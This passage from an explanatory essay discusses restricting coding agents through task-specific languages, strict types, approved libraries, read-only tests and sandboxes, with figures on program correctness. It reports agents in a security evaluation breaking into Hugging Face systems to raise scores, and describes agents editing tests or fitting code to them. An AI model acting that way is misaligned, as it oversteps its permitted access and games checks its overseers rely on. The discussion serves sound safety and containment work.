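FlashFill cannot delete a file or open a network connection, and in its simplest language it cannot write a lookup table of test answers. Its designers did not have to predict these misuses, because the language cannot express them. A coding agent can usually use a general-purpose language and a command line, but a supervisor can remove some of that access.

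The learning-theory bound for random tests gives an idea of what she would gain. Suppose the agent may only combine ten steps, each chosen from 32 permitted operations. There are then 32¹⁰ = 2⁵⁰ possible programs, and about 380 random tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that a program which passes them all has an error rate of at most 10%. For arbitrary programs of 1,000 bits, the number was about 7,000. This restriction helps only if some permitted program does what the user wants. Padhi and colleagues' smallest language was so restricted that it contained no solution.

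Restrictions differ in what they exclude.

| Restriction | What it rules out | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language for one kind of task | Everything outside the task | Wrong programs that the language can express | Somebody must design the language |
| Strict types | Operations on data of the wrong kind or size | Wrong values of the right type | More to specify, and less familiar code |
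| A list of approved libraries | Calls to unknown code | Misuse of approved code | The agent may write its own, worse version |
| Read-only tests and no network access | Editing tests, fetching answers, reaching other systems | Code fitted to the tests | A person must step in when the task needs more |

Task-specific languages come closest to what made program synthesis work, and 3DGen shows that agents can use one. But restricting agents to such languages gives up the main attraction of coding agents, which is that people can give them tasks for which nobody has designed a language. A reasonable compromise is to use these languages for the parts of a system that suit them, like parsing messages or querying data.

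Strict general-purpose languages exclude less. In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits gives the example of a matrix multiplication function, which an ordinary compiler checks for receiving two arrays. With "dependent types", which can refer to values, the compiler can also check that the number of columns in the first matrix equals the number of rows in the second. A related technique filters a model's output token by token, so that it can only write code the checker would accept. Livshits considers this viable for many syntax errors but unproven at scale. He also describes large projects in the proof language Lean as substantial manual efforts. The biggest one he cites, Lean's own compiler, has between 150,000 and 200,000 lines.

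Stricter languages have not so far made models' programs more correct overall. On the contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used, 36% of Rust programs were fully correct, against 35% of C programs, although Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that C allows. Java and Python reached 45% and 43%. In the interceptor experiment, 18 of 23 attempts in Python passed the initial screen, compared with 17 of 23 in Rust and 13 of 23 in Pascal, perhaps because models have seen less Pascal. The Rust programs that passed had faults in fewer parts of the task than those in the other two languages, but the mistake about circles occurred in all three. A compiler can check that a radius is a number, but not whether it belongs to the circle intended in the specification.

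Permissions, by contrast, limit what the agent can do while it works and need not change the program it delivers. Ozer and Nti ran their agents' code in disposable containers without network access, so that cheating could harm nothing outside the experiment. They recount a case from July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI security evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. A container can limit the damage when an agent looks for a way around the task, though it cannot make the agent understand an instruction such as "remove duplicates".

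For ordinary requests, a good model largely doesn't need a restricted language, because its training gives most of the bad programs that Python allows a negligible chance of appearing. This is why unrestricted agents are useful at all. But training only makes those programs improbable, whereas a language that cannot express them excludes them permanently. Further training can change the probabilities, and if it rewards passing tests, it can make bad programs that pass the tests more likely.
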